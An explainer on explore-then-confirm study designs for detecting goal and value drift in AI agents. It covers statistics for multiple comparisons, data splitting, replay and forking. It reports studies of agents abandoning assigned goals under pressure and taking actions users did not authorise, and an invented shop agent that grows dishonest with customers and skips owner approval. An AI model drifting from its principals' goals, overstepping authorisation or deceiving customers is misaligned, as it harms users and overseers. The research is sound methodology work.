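# Explore-then-confirm designs for studying drift in AI agents with repeated runs

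## What is an explore-then-confirm study of agent drift?

An explore-then-confirm study of agent drift is a two-stage experiment on an AI agent whose goals or values may change while it works. In the exploratory stage, researchers run the agent many times and search the records for signs of such changes. They pick the few that look most convincing and write down how they will test each one. In the confirmatory stage, they run the agent again and use only the new runs to test whether those changes reappear. Psychologists described the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research in the 1950s.

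### Agents, runs and drift

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. To let a model act, developers add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions and tools such as a browser or a payment system, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. The AI developer Anthropic also calls the scaffold an agent harness on its engineering blog. The model and scaffold together make an agent. The model can read only the text that fits in its context window, which has a maximum length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Many agents therefore also have a persistent memory, which consists of notes or files that the scaffold saves at the end of one session and shows the model in later ones.

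A run is one execution of an agent from a defined starting state to a defined end. Two runs from the same starting state seldom match, because models usually generate text partly at random and simulated environments often draw their events at random. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and determines its draws. Changing the seed gives new random draws from the same setup. Experimenters can give two agents the same sequence of events by using the same seed for the environment, though the text the models generate may still vary.

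Runs of the same agent can differ so much that a single run gives the wrong idea of how it behaves. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, capable models make a profit in most runs. However, the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that every model also has some runs in which it falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. These meltdowns show no clear link with the context window filling up.

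Drift is a lasting change in an agent's goals, values or conduct over a run, measured against its starting point and against a control arm. An arm is a group of runs that share one experimental condition. The control arm helps separate drift from responses to changing circumstances. For example, an agent that runs a shop may stop offering discounts simply because cash is short. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses narrower definitions, reserving "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because biases have built up in memory, and "memory drift" for stored knowledge that gradually departs from the truth. Memory drift can occur without goal drift, as when an agent misremembers its stock levels but keeps its goals.

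### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured drift in an agent that manages the portfolio of a fictional fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, sets the agent's goal, which is either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step of the simulation is one trading quarter, in which the agent reads news and growth forecasts, looks up emissions, and buys and sells shares. The fast-growing companies are the heavy emitters, so the agent cannot serve both goals at once.

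The experimenters then pushed the agent towards the other goal, called the competing goal. They showed it news of rival funds doing better and emails from unhappy investors, and once it gave way they added articles praising the new direction. None of these messages ordered the agent to change its goal. A seed determined which messages appeared, so every model saw the same ones under the same seed. In a harder version, "goal switching", the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when the fund had reached that size.

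To score drift, Arike and colleagues paired each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. The drift score is *b* − *e*, where *b* is the share of the available money that the agent put into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run and *e* is the same share in the run under test. If *e* is larger, the score is zero. For example, if the baseline agent invested 80% of its money in line with its goal and the pressured agent invested 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measured drift through inaction, as the share of the final portfolio made up of stocks from the temporary phase that the agent should have sold. The team averaged the results over 20 seeds. They scored trades because a model's own account of its goals may be unreliable, and they made no claim about what goes on inside the model.

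All four models drifted under pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. These figures probably overstate the pressure's effect, since every baseline run used a more forceful prompt that told the agent to pursue its one goal and ignore the other. When the pressured runs also used the forceful prompt, drift almost disappeared. The goal-switching runs give firmer evidence because they used the forceful wording throughout. In these runs, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters with the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases scored zero in all 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell its old holdings, even after 64 quarters.

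Arike and colleagues also looked for a cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain it alone. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own actions with meaningless sentences, drift rose with the number of such examples. They concluded that models tend to copy whatever pattern of behaviour fills their context, though they regard this evidence as only suggestive.

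Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, took the same simulation to newer models, with 10 seeds per experiment. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from a lapse. Where the earlier score accumulated over the run, theirs describes the portfolio at each quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) / total budget

An agent with all its money in aligned stocks scores 0, one with all of it in misaligned stocks scores 1, and one with an even split scores 0.5. Over 30 quarters of pressure to move away from profit, GPT-4o mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations. GPT-4o mini's drift seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a forceful prompt removes most drift of this kind. However, Menon and colleagues had changed the prompt, the messages and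 the score, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

The newer models were less steady when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and let them continue for 10 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal, and in the longest goal-switching version of the takeover only GPT-5.1 did. The pressure experiment started from a single GPT-4o mini run, so we can't tell how much its results depend on the details of that run. In a second simulation, where the agent sets the order of an emergency room queue, most of the models recovered after the takeover. The experiments ended in February 2026, so they don't cover models released since.

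Both teams knew where to look for drift because they had built the competing goal into the simulation. An agent that works for a long time with its own memory might change in a direction nobody anticipated, so researchers have to search for the change.

### The invented shop agent

In an invented example, an agent with persistent memory manages a simulated shop for 200 sessions. It orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and reports to an owner. Researchers track 40 value scores, each measuring one value or tendency, such as honesty towards customers, generosity with refunds or readiness to ask the owner before a large purchase. They carry out 10 exploratory runs with the memory on and 10 in which they wipe it after every session. Cash, stock and customer accounts carry over between sessions in both arms, so the only planned difference is whether the agent's memory is wiped.

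Some of the scores are simple counts, such as the share of refund requests the agent grants. Others need a model judge, a language model that reads a session's transcript and grades it. A transcript alone is not always enough. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, and an honesty score for the shop has to catch the same kind of mismatch. For every run and score, the researchers calculate the change from the opening sessions to the closing ones. They then compare the typical change in the two arms, which gives them 40 comparisons.

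Real experiments have used similar arms. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether stored memories make agents choose worse settings when they use tools. It compares biased memories with neutral ones and with no memory, and counts only the biased condition's excess over the neutral one as drift. The invented shop has no arm with neutral memories, so a difference between its two arms could come from what the notes contain or just from the agent having notes to read.

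Wiping an agent's memory can also make a comparison trivial. *Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on agents that edit their own instructions, describes a planned condition that restores the original instructions and clears the memory. The model then receives the same input as in the control condition, so it cannot drift, apart from random variation. The shop avoids this problem because the business keeps changing. Even an agent without memory faces a different shop in session 200 than in session 1, and it may behave differently as a result.

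### The design in order

The study of the invented shop would go as follows.

1. The researchers carry out the exploratory runs, here the 20 runs in two arms. An exploratory run is one whose results they may search freely for hypotheses.
2. They search. They can compare the arms on all 40 scores, read transcripts, look at particular stretches of sessions or make up a new score because something odd caught their eye. With so many places to look, some differences will seem striking by luck alone.
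3. They reduce what they found to a short list of hypotheses. Suppose that three changes stand out when the memory is on: the agent becomes less honest with customers, refuses more refunds and asks the owner for approval less often. Each hypothesis names a score and the direction in which it should move relative to the wiped arm.
4. They write a frozen plan, a dated and unalterable record of the hypotheses, measures, tests, run numbers and exclusion rules. Psychologists call this preregistration, and Binney and colleagues, in a guide for neuropsychologists, require a timestamped document that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
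5. They carry out the holdout runs, again in both arms and with fresh seeds. A holdout run serves only to test hypotheses that the researchers fixed before anyone saw its results.
6. They apply one test to each hypothesis, the one in the plan. If they notice something else in the holdout runs, it becomes a new lead, and testing it would take further runs.
7. They report every result, including the hypotheses that failed, and state how many scores they searched to arrive at the list.

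### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Exploratory research produces hypotheses, and confirmatory research tests them. Both may use the same calculation. A researcher who compares the honesty score between the two arms of the shop is exploring if she decided to look at honesty after seeing those same runs. She is confirming if she specified the score, the expected direction of the difference and the test before she saw the runs.

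*Preregistration: Why, What, Where?* treats exploratory and confirmatory research as separate but complementary stages of inquiry, and cites a work from 1883 for the practice of committing to an analysis in advance. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot discussed the distinction fully in a 1956 article, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues translated in 2014 as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research*. He allowed researchers to use statistical tests while exploring, provided they understood that the results did not count as evidence. He reasoned that a researcher who searches material for interesting results finds chance patterns along with real ones. For hypothesis testing, he wanted precise hypotheses and a procedure registered in advance. In *back to future*, Zwaan (2014), who had accepted the translation as a journal editor, reports that the translators could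 find only two citations of the original.

According to Busato (2024), writing in *The Low Countries*, De Groot accepted exploration as preliminary work but thought it virtually useless unless precise hypotheses and tests followed. He objected to researchers who set out to test a theory, did the work badly and then called it exploratory to excuse its faults.

Others worried about how researchers could prove that they had made a decision before seeing the data. Lakens, in *Preregistration and Transparency*, quotes the psychologist David Bakan, who wondered about a central registry for such decisions and passed on a colleague's suggestion that researchers mail themselves a letter, so that the postmark would prove the date. Decades later, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012), in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, complained that psychologists still almost never committed to a method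 of analysis before they saw their data. They were therefore free to adjust the analysis until it gave the result they wanted, and reviewers and readers had almost no way to tell how much they had adjusted it.

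## Why does a drift hypothesis need runs that did not suggest it?

Runs that suggested a hypothesis will nearly always seem to support it, because researchers chose the hypothesis to fit those runs. Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) traces complaints about the practice to the 1940s and cites evidence that it is still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. Researchers could avoid it by testing only the hypotheses they had before they saw any data, but they would then miss any drift they hadn't thought of. The statistician John Tukey made this objection in 1969.

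### False findings among 40 scores

Suppose persistent memory has no effect on any of the invented shop agent's 40 value scores. A difference between the arms counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large in 5% of studies or fewer. Each of the 40 comparisons therefore has a 5% chance of a false finding, and the researchers should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 false findings. If the scores are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) get 34% for 8 tests and 64% for 20 with the same calculation.

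The researchers in the example had three leads. With 40 independent scores and no drift, three or more significant differences would appear in about 32% of studies.

Scores from the same runs are probably not independent. If a run happens to start with a cash shortage, the agent might both refuse refunds and mislead customers about them. The expected number of false findings is still two, but they tend to cluster, so some studies have none and others have several. Three changes that appear together may therefore come from one chance event.

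The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 tests the threshold becomes 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This works if the researchers made exactly those 40 comparisons. But their search went beyond the 40 scores, and they can't count the comparisons they would have made if the runs had looked different.

Gelman and colleagues describe a researcher who used a survey of about 2,000 people to claim that very attractive parents have more daughters. In his data, 52% of their babies were girls, compared with 44% for everyone else. He had compared the highest of five attractiveness ratings with the other four combined, in one of several waves of the survey. The result had a p-value of 0.015, which passes a threshold of 0.05. But Gelman and colleagues counted 20 equally plausible comparisons, and correcting for that many lowers the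 threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which the result does not pass. They had to count the comparisons afterwards, and someone else might have reached a different number.

### Why new runs restore the error rate

Researchers who test a hypothesis on new runs don't need to count the comparisons they made while searching for it. Let *E* stand for the exploratory runs and *N* for the holdout runs. The search is a procedure *h* that takes *E* and picks one null hypothesis, *k* = *h*(*E*), such as "memory makes no difference to honesty". The argument depends on three assumptions.

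1. **Selection from the exploratory runs only.** The researchers choose *k* and its test without using any information about the results in *N*.
2. **Independence.** The chance variation in *N* has no statistical connection with the chance variation in *E*.
3. **A valid test.** If someone had fixed a true null hypothesis *k* in advance, the test would wrongly reject it on *N* with a probability of at most α, for example 5%.

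For every true null hypothesis *k* that the search might select, it follows that

Pr(test of *k* rejects on *N* | *h*(*E*) = *k*) = Pr(test of *k* rejects on *N*) ≤ α

The left-hand side is the error rate among studies in which the search picked *k*. That choice depends only on *E*, which carries no information about the chance variation in *N*, so we can drop the condition. The inequality is the third assumption. Since the limit holds for every *k*, it also holds on average over all the hypotheses the search could have chosen.

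The argument places no restriction on *h*, so the researchers can make thousands of comparisons or follow a hunch from one strange transcript. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) gives the general form of this result. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) calls the selection step "completely unconstrained" as long as it is independent of the second part of the data, so there can even be infinitely many possible hypotheses.

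The assumptions can fail. The exploratory and holdout runs may not be independent if they share environment seeds, and a test is invalid if it treats the 200 sessions of one run as 200 separate observations.

Some hypotheses also have no clear meaning for a new run. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (Dharamshi, Zou and Witten, 2026) cites a demonstration that splitting the data does not solve the problem of testing for differences between groups found by a clustering algorithm. In the shop, researchers might sort the exploratory runs into "drifters" and "non-drifters" by their scores and then ask whether the two groups differ in honesty. A holdout run belongs to neither group until someone sorts it, and if they use the same scores, the sorting itself will make the groups differ. A hypothesis about the two arms avoids this problem because the experimenters assign each run to an arm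 before it starts.

The researchers still have to correct for the number of hypotheses they carry forward. Three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false finding, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/3, or about 0.017. They don't need to use 0.05/40, because they don't test the other 37 scores on the holdout runs, and those scores therefore cannot produce a false finding there. With 10 runs per arm, a threshold of 0.05/3 requires a difference between the arms of about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 1.7 for 0.05/40.

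A correction on the original data also gives a weaker guarantee than new data do. Neufeld and colleagues simulated datasets in which one candidate had a large true effect and the rest had none. In each dataset they picked the candidate with the largest estimate and put a Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence interval around it. Overall, 98% of these intervals contained the selected candidate's true effect, but only 81% did when chance had made the wrong candidate win. An interval from independent new data keeps its stated coverage whichever candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues accept that statisticians disagree about whether a method must keep its coverage for every possible winner.

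### Inflated estimates

Selection also exaggerates real drift. Suppose persistent memory lowers the honesty score by 0.5 standard deviations, measured across runs in the same arm. With 10 runs per arm, the estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/10), or about 0.45 standard deviations. To be significant in a two-sided t-test at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 2.1 standard errors from zero, or about 0.94 standard deviations, which is nearly twice the true effect.

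Even an estimate equal to the true value of 0.5 would therefore not be significant. Fewer than one in five studies would produce a significant result, nearly always because chance made the drift look almost twice as large as it is, or larger. The significant estimates average roughly 1.2, so researchers who follow up only significant differences will, on average, start the second stage with an estimate more than double the true value.

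Statistically significant results tend to overstate the true effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The size of the exaggeration depends on power, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives an example with a true effect of 0.20 and a power of 13%, where only estimates above 0.49 or below -0.49 are significant. At the same power, significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average, according to *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020). *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the relative exaggeration always falls as power rises.

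Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. Neufeld and colleagues put ordinary 90% intervals around the largest of several estimates. When no candidate had a real effect, fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the true value. Coverage was 78% with moderate effects and 89% with strong ones, because a strong effect tends to produce the largest estimate despite the noise.

A stricter threshold reduces false findings but exaggerates the real ones more, because it lowers the power. If the shop researchers applied the 0.05/40 threshold to their exploratory runs, a true drift of 0.5 could pass only if its estimate were above about 1.7.

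The holdout estimate doesn't have this bias, because nobody selected the hypothesis for its results in those runs. If the true shift is 0.5, the holdout estimates will average 0.5. The researchers should therefore expect the drift to look smaller the second time, even when it is real. A holdout stage planned to detect a shift of 1.2 would have far too few runs. If they published only the significant holdout estimates, the winner's curse would return.

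### Scenario selection in an authorization benchmark

Experimenters can also select the situations in which they test an agent. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 648 tasks that test whether agents do more than the user has authorised. In one task, the user asks for a poll to schedule a meeting, and some agents also look up the voters' profiles or send out calendar invitations. A single such action counts as "authorization drift", so the benchmark measures overreach within a task, not a lasting change from the agent's starting point. Its construction still shows how selecting the test situations can inflate a rate.

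Two models each attempted every candidate scenario four times. An automatic filter accepted a scenario if at least 2 of these 8 runs contained one of the unauthorised actions built into the scenario, and at least one run included all the tool calls the task required. When a scenario failed, a language model revised it and the two models tried again, for up to three rounds. Of the 647 scenarios that entered this process, 333 passed and 314 went to human review.

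If agents overreach in a scenario 10% of the time and the rollouts are independent, the chance that at least 2 of 8 rollouts show it is 1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or 19%. A scenario that passes must have a rate of at least 25% in those rollouts. The same calculation gives the following figures for other true rates.

| True rate of overreach | Chance of at least 2 in 8 rollouts | Average rate in those rollouts, if the scenario passes |
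|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 26% |
| 10% | 19% | 28% |
| 25% | 63% | 34% |
| 50% | 96% | 51% |

Repeated attempts let more scenarios through. A scenario with a true overreach rate of 10% would meet the requirement at least once in three rounds 46% of the time, even if the revisions changed nothing. The revisions probably did increase overreach. An average of 1.02 out of 8 rollouts showed overreach in the first round and 2.01 in the second, which included only scenarios that had failed the first. Most had failed for too little overreach, so luck alone is unlikely to have doubled the average. Cao and colleagues had also instructed the revising model to strengthen any cue that the agents ignored.

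The final rates appear to come from fresh rollouts. Cao and colleagues describe the evaluation as a later step on the finished dataset, and they count its 25,207 rollouts separately from the 13,064 in the filter. However, they do not state outright that they excluded the filter's rollouts, and both of the filter's models are among the 13 they evaluated. If the rollouts were fresh, a scenario with a true rate of 10% enters the final average at about 10%, even if it passed the filter by chance.

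Repeating the scenarios in new runs doesn't make them typical of ordinary work. The 13 models overreached in 3% to 61% of runs, on tasks that the experimenters had chosen and revised to tempt them. Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how common overreach is in normal use.

The filter may also have affected the comparison between models, because it favoured scenarios that tempted the two models used in it. One of these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had the highest rate of all 13 models, at 61%, but the other, Llama-3.3-70B, had a rate of only 17%, so being used in the filter does not by itself give a model a high rate. Testing the 13 models on new scenarios, filtered with other models, would show whether the ranking holds.

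### Data splitting since Cox

Long before anyone ran experiments on AI agents, researchers were splitting their data into one part for choosing hypotheses and another for testing them. The standard reference is a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox, who calculated how much statistical power the method loses. He didn't claim to have invented the method, and in a 1977 review he described it as well known.

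*A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) restates Cox's example. A researcher has samples from several groups and knows that at most one group has a mean above zero. She divides each sample in two, uses the first parts to find the group with the largest mean, and tests that group only on its second part. Cox compared this with a test that uses all the data and corrects for the number of groups. He counted a success only when the researcher picked the right group and found a significant result.

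Suppose there are 10 groups, the significance level is 10%, and 40% of the data is used to choose which group to test. If the true mean is four full-sample standard errors above zero, splitting succeeds 79% of the time and the test on all the data succeeds 95% of the time. At two standard errors, the figures are 26% and 37%. Cox put the overall efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which he considered quite high. The comparison favours the full-data test because it assumes a known number of groups, which that test's correction requires. A free search through transcripts has no such number.

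Cox's main objection to splitting data at random was that two people could split the same data and get different answers. Vovk tested this by splitting each of 10 simulated datasets 100 times. When power was moderate, significance depended heavily on the split. He proposes replacing p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid when researchers average it over many splits.

An explore-then-confirm study of agents avoids Cox's objection because it collects new runs for confirmation instead of randomly splitting a fixed dataset. The researchers can use the whole first batch for exploration, but they have to pay for a second.

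The shop researchers can still improve on plain data splitting. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* proves that data splitting is "inadmissible" when the supply of possible hypotheses is unlimited, meaning that another procedure protects equally well against false findings and is never less powerful, and sometimes more. For example, the researchers could use the exploratory runs to draw up a reserve list of hypotheses and state in their frozen plan that they will test these only if all three main hypotheses pass. Adding the reserve list would not require a stricter threshold for the main three.

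### One multilevel model of all the runs

Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers usually need neither a correction nor, by extension, a split. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about false findings in the usual sense than about getting the direction or size of an effect wrong. They recommend estimating all the effects together in a multilevel model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the overall average. Noisy estimates move further than precise ones. This is called partial pooling, and in its simplest form the calculation is

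pooled estimate = (μ/σ_θ² + *y*/σ_y²) / (1/σ_θ² + 1/σ_y²)

Here *y* is the raw estimate for one score, σ_y is its standard error, μ is the average true shift across the scores, and σ_θ is the standard deviation of the true shifts. If the shop's true shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, an estimate of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.45 shrinks to 0.37, with an uncertainty of 0.25. The raw estimate was 2.7 standard errors from zero and the pooled estimate is only 1.5, so it no longer stands out. In a real analysis, the model would estimate μ and σ_θ from the data.

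Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model in a simulation based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. The true effects differed only slightly between schools, and there were 28 pairs to compare. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulated studies, while the multilevel model did so in 5%. When ordinary tests found a difference, its direction was correct only 63% of the time, compared with 89% for the model. The model was more accurate partly because it found far fewer significant differences.

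For the shop, such a model would reduce both the false findings and the inflated estimates among the 40 listed scores, and it could use every run for both purposes. Its main difficulty is that the scores measure different things. Gelman and colleagues point out that their examples worked well because all the estimates concerned the same phenomenon, with no prior reason to expect one effect to be larger than another. They say that modeling many different outcomes takes more work. Honesty, generosity with refunds and readiness to ask for approval may not belong in one distribution, and the amount of shrinkage depends on whether they are modeled together.

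Researchers sometimes rely on the argument where it may not apply. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements, cites it as a reason to make no further correction, noting that its model included random effects for participants and for the conclusions they read. However, a model shrinks only the effects that it pools. If the shop researchers gave each run a random effect but estimated the 40 shifts separately, none of those 40 comparisons would be protected. The study's analyses were also preregistered, so its results did not come from a free search.

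A multilevel model cannot account for comparisons that are left out of it. If a researcher makes up a score after reading a transcript, the model handles it like any other score and doesn't account for the ones she considered and dropped. It also cannot detect a fault that affected the whole exploratory batch, such as a payment tool that failed only while the memory-on runs were running. New runs can deal with both problems, provided that the fault doesn't recur. The shop researchers could also combine the two methods, using a multilevel model to rank their exploratory leads and estimate their sizes more realistically, then testing the best leads on holdout runs.

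## What can be rerun with an agent but not with a person?

Experimenters who study agents can return to the starting state, or to any later point they saved, and run the agent again as many times as their budget allows. Researchers who study how people's values change over ten years can't send the same people back to the start to see whether the change happens again. They can recruit another cohort, but its members will live through different years, and the study will take another ten years. Otherwise, they can split the sample they already have.

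### What splitting a sample costs

*Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects* (Fafchamps and Labonne, 2017) describes a procedure for political scientists. A third party divides the dataset at random and gives the researchers one part. They may analyse it however they like, taking advice from seminar audiences and referees. Once a journal has accepted the paper, the researchers apply the final analysis unchanged to the other part, and the journal publishes those results.

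A real effect then has to pass two tests, each on only part of the data. Fafchamps and Labonne give its chance of passing both as

power = Φ(δ√(*sN*/4) − *z*₁) × Φ(δ√((1 − *s*)*N*/4) − *z*₂)

*N* is the number of people, half of whom receive the treatment. δ is the true effect in standard deviations, *s* is the share of the sample used for exploration, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The critical value *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% threshold, and *z*₂ is higher because the second test includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of hypotheses carried forward.

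Their simulations assume 100 hypotheses, one of which describes a real effect. About five false ones pass the exploratory test by chance, so the researchers carry forward about six. With 3,000 people split into equal halves and an effect of 0.2, the real effect passes the first test 97% of the time and the second 89% of the time, for a power of 87%. If the researchers instead wrote down 10 hypotheses in advance and tested them on everyone, they would detect the effect almost every time it was on their list. If it had only a 75% chance of being on the list, their power would fall to 75%, and splitting would be better. With splitting, an effect of 0.1 requires about 10,000 people for a power of 80%. Equal halves gave more power than a 30/70 or 70/30 split.

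Anderson and Magruder report a smaller loss in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (2017). When all the hypotheses are equally plausible and interesting, their improved version of splitting makes 90% as many discoveries as the best possible advance plan. When some hypotheses matter more than others, they recommend specifying the important ones in advance and using a split sample to look for more. This hybrid can detect more than any plan written entirely in advance. The shop researchers could do the same by naming honesty as a hypothesis before the first run and leaving the other scores for exploration.

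Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting the sample when an expensive treatment keeps it small. Suppose 20 human shopkeepers took part in the invented study, 10 in each arm, and one of the 40 scores had a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations. By the formula above, splitting the shopkeepers into halves would leave about a 1% chance of detecting that effect. The human version would also lack a control arm, because researchers can't erase a shopkeeper's memory every evening.

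### Four ways to rerun an agent

"Running the agent again" can mean four different operations, and they answer different questions about drift.

| Operation | What stays the same | What changes | Question about drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The setup, the starting state and every random draw | Nothing | How did this run come to drift? |
| Restart with fresh seeds | The setup, the starting state and the arm | Everything random from the first session onwards | How often does drift arise in this setup? |
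| Fork from a snapshot | The setup and the whole history up to the snapshot | Everything random after the snapshot | What follows from this history? |
| New deployment | The model and usually the scaffold | The users, tasks, environment and memory | Does the drift arise in other settings? |

An exact replay helps researchers find faults. If the shop agent lies to a customer in session 140, they can replay the run with more detailed logging and see which note or tool result the agent read just before it lied. But an exact replay can't serve as a holdout run, because it would reproduce the drift whether it arose by chance or had a lasting cause.

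Researchers get the holdout runs in an explore-then-confirm study by restarting the agent. Each time, it starts with an empty memory and the same opening stock, but new random seeds change the customers, deliveries and wording.

### Why exact replay is hard

A model scores every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks a token other than the highest-scoring one. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should produce the same output every time, but in practice the output often varies.

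Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences hardly ever matter, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, one can change which token scores highest. That token then becomes part of the model's input, so the rest of the text may also differ.

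Rounding produces different answers between runs only if the computer adds the numbers in a different order. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab investigated why the order changes. Willison (2025), who quotes the findings on his blog, reports that the Lab attributed the changes to the load on the server and rejected the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the server groups the additions. An experimenter's results can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same model at that moment. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post about the work, the Lab sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. After it replaced the routines that were sensitive to batch size, all 1,000 completions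 were identical.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the batch size and the number and version of graphics processors can also significantly change a model's responses. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, are especially sensitive because a small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain. Long agent runs are sensitive for the same reason. If each of the shop's 200 sessions had a 1% chance of departing from the original, only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of replays would match it to the end.

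Experimenters who run an open model on their own machines can avoid most of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program that serves language models. The mode builds on the Lab's routines and accepts a seed for each request, so runs are repeatable even at temperatures above zero. It slows the model by 34% on average, compared with 62% for the Lab's own version. Users of a commercial agent may not have this option. In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) could not set a seed for the model in OpenAI's Codex coding agent, so they repeated each comparison two or three times.

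The environment also has to behave identically in each run. For *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted repeatable programming tasks to train a coding agent. They ran the correct solution to each candidate task three times and rejected the task if its test results varied. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another, even though no language model was involved in the check. The causes included time zone conversion and the order in which programs went through unordered data. To keep the internet from changing the results, they froze the software packages that the tasks download and recorded replies from outside websites to play back later.

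Restarts and forks don't need to be exactly repeatable, because researchers use them to get new random draws. Nondeterminism does no harm there if it affects both arms in the same way. Server load may differ between day and night, so the shop researchers should not run one arm in the daytime and the other at night. Akewar and Ranjan randomised the order within each pair.

### What a fork can show

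Suppose the shop agent becomes steadily less honest in one of the invented exploratory runs, and the researchers saved a snapshot after session 100. They start 10 forks from the snapshot, and 8 end with a dishonest agent. They also restart the shop 20 times from session 1, and only one run ends that way. These results are compatible because the agent usually becomes dishonest from the state it was in after session 100, but it seldom gets into such a state. Researchers who ran only the forks would think the drift was common, and they might dismiss it as a fluke if they ran only the restarts.

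The takeover experiments by Menon and colleagues resemble forks because they tested how newer models continued a run that had already drifted, not how often those models would produce such a run themselves.

Forks can also show when a run's outcome became settled. Let *Y* be the change in the honesty score by the end of a run and *S* the agent's state at the snapshot. Then

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *S*)]

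The variance across restarts is the sum of two parts: the variance explained by the histories up to the snapshot, and the variance that remains given those histories. Researchers can estimate the remaining variance by forking several runs and measuring how much the forks from each snapshot differ. Suppose the total variance is 1, and the remaining variance is 0.8 at session 50 and 0.3 at session 150. The histories then account for 20% of the variance by session 50 and 70% by session 150. Half the variance arises between those sessions, so researchers should look for the cause mainly there.

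Researchers can test a suspected cause by changing one thing at the point where the runs split. If they suspect a note that reads "customers rarely check delivery dates", they can restore the same snapshot many times, delete the note in half of the copies and compare how the copies continue. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun et al., 2026) uses this kind of comparison to train agents that answer questions by searching documents. The method restores the agent's tools twice at a saved decision point. One copy takes the action the agent originally chose, the other takes an alternative, and the same unchanged model finishes both. The method treats the difference between the two final scores as one noisy measurement and relies on the average over many pairs.

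The result from a single pair of copies can easily be misleading. Akewar and Ranjan measured how much time a snapshot saves when a coding agent crashes by comparing pairs of copies, one with the snapshot and one without. In 5 of the 24 situations they tested, the snapshot saved time in one of the first two pairs and added time in the other.

Forks from one snapshot share one history, so they are not independent evidence about runs in general. To claim that such notes make the agent dishonest in any run, the researchers need to find similar notes in new runs and fork those.

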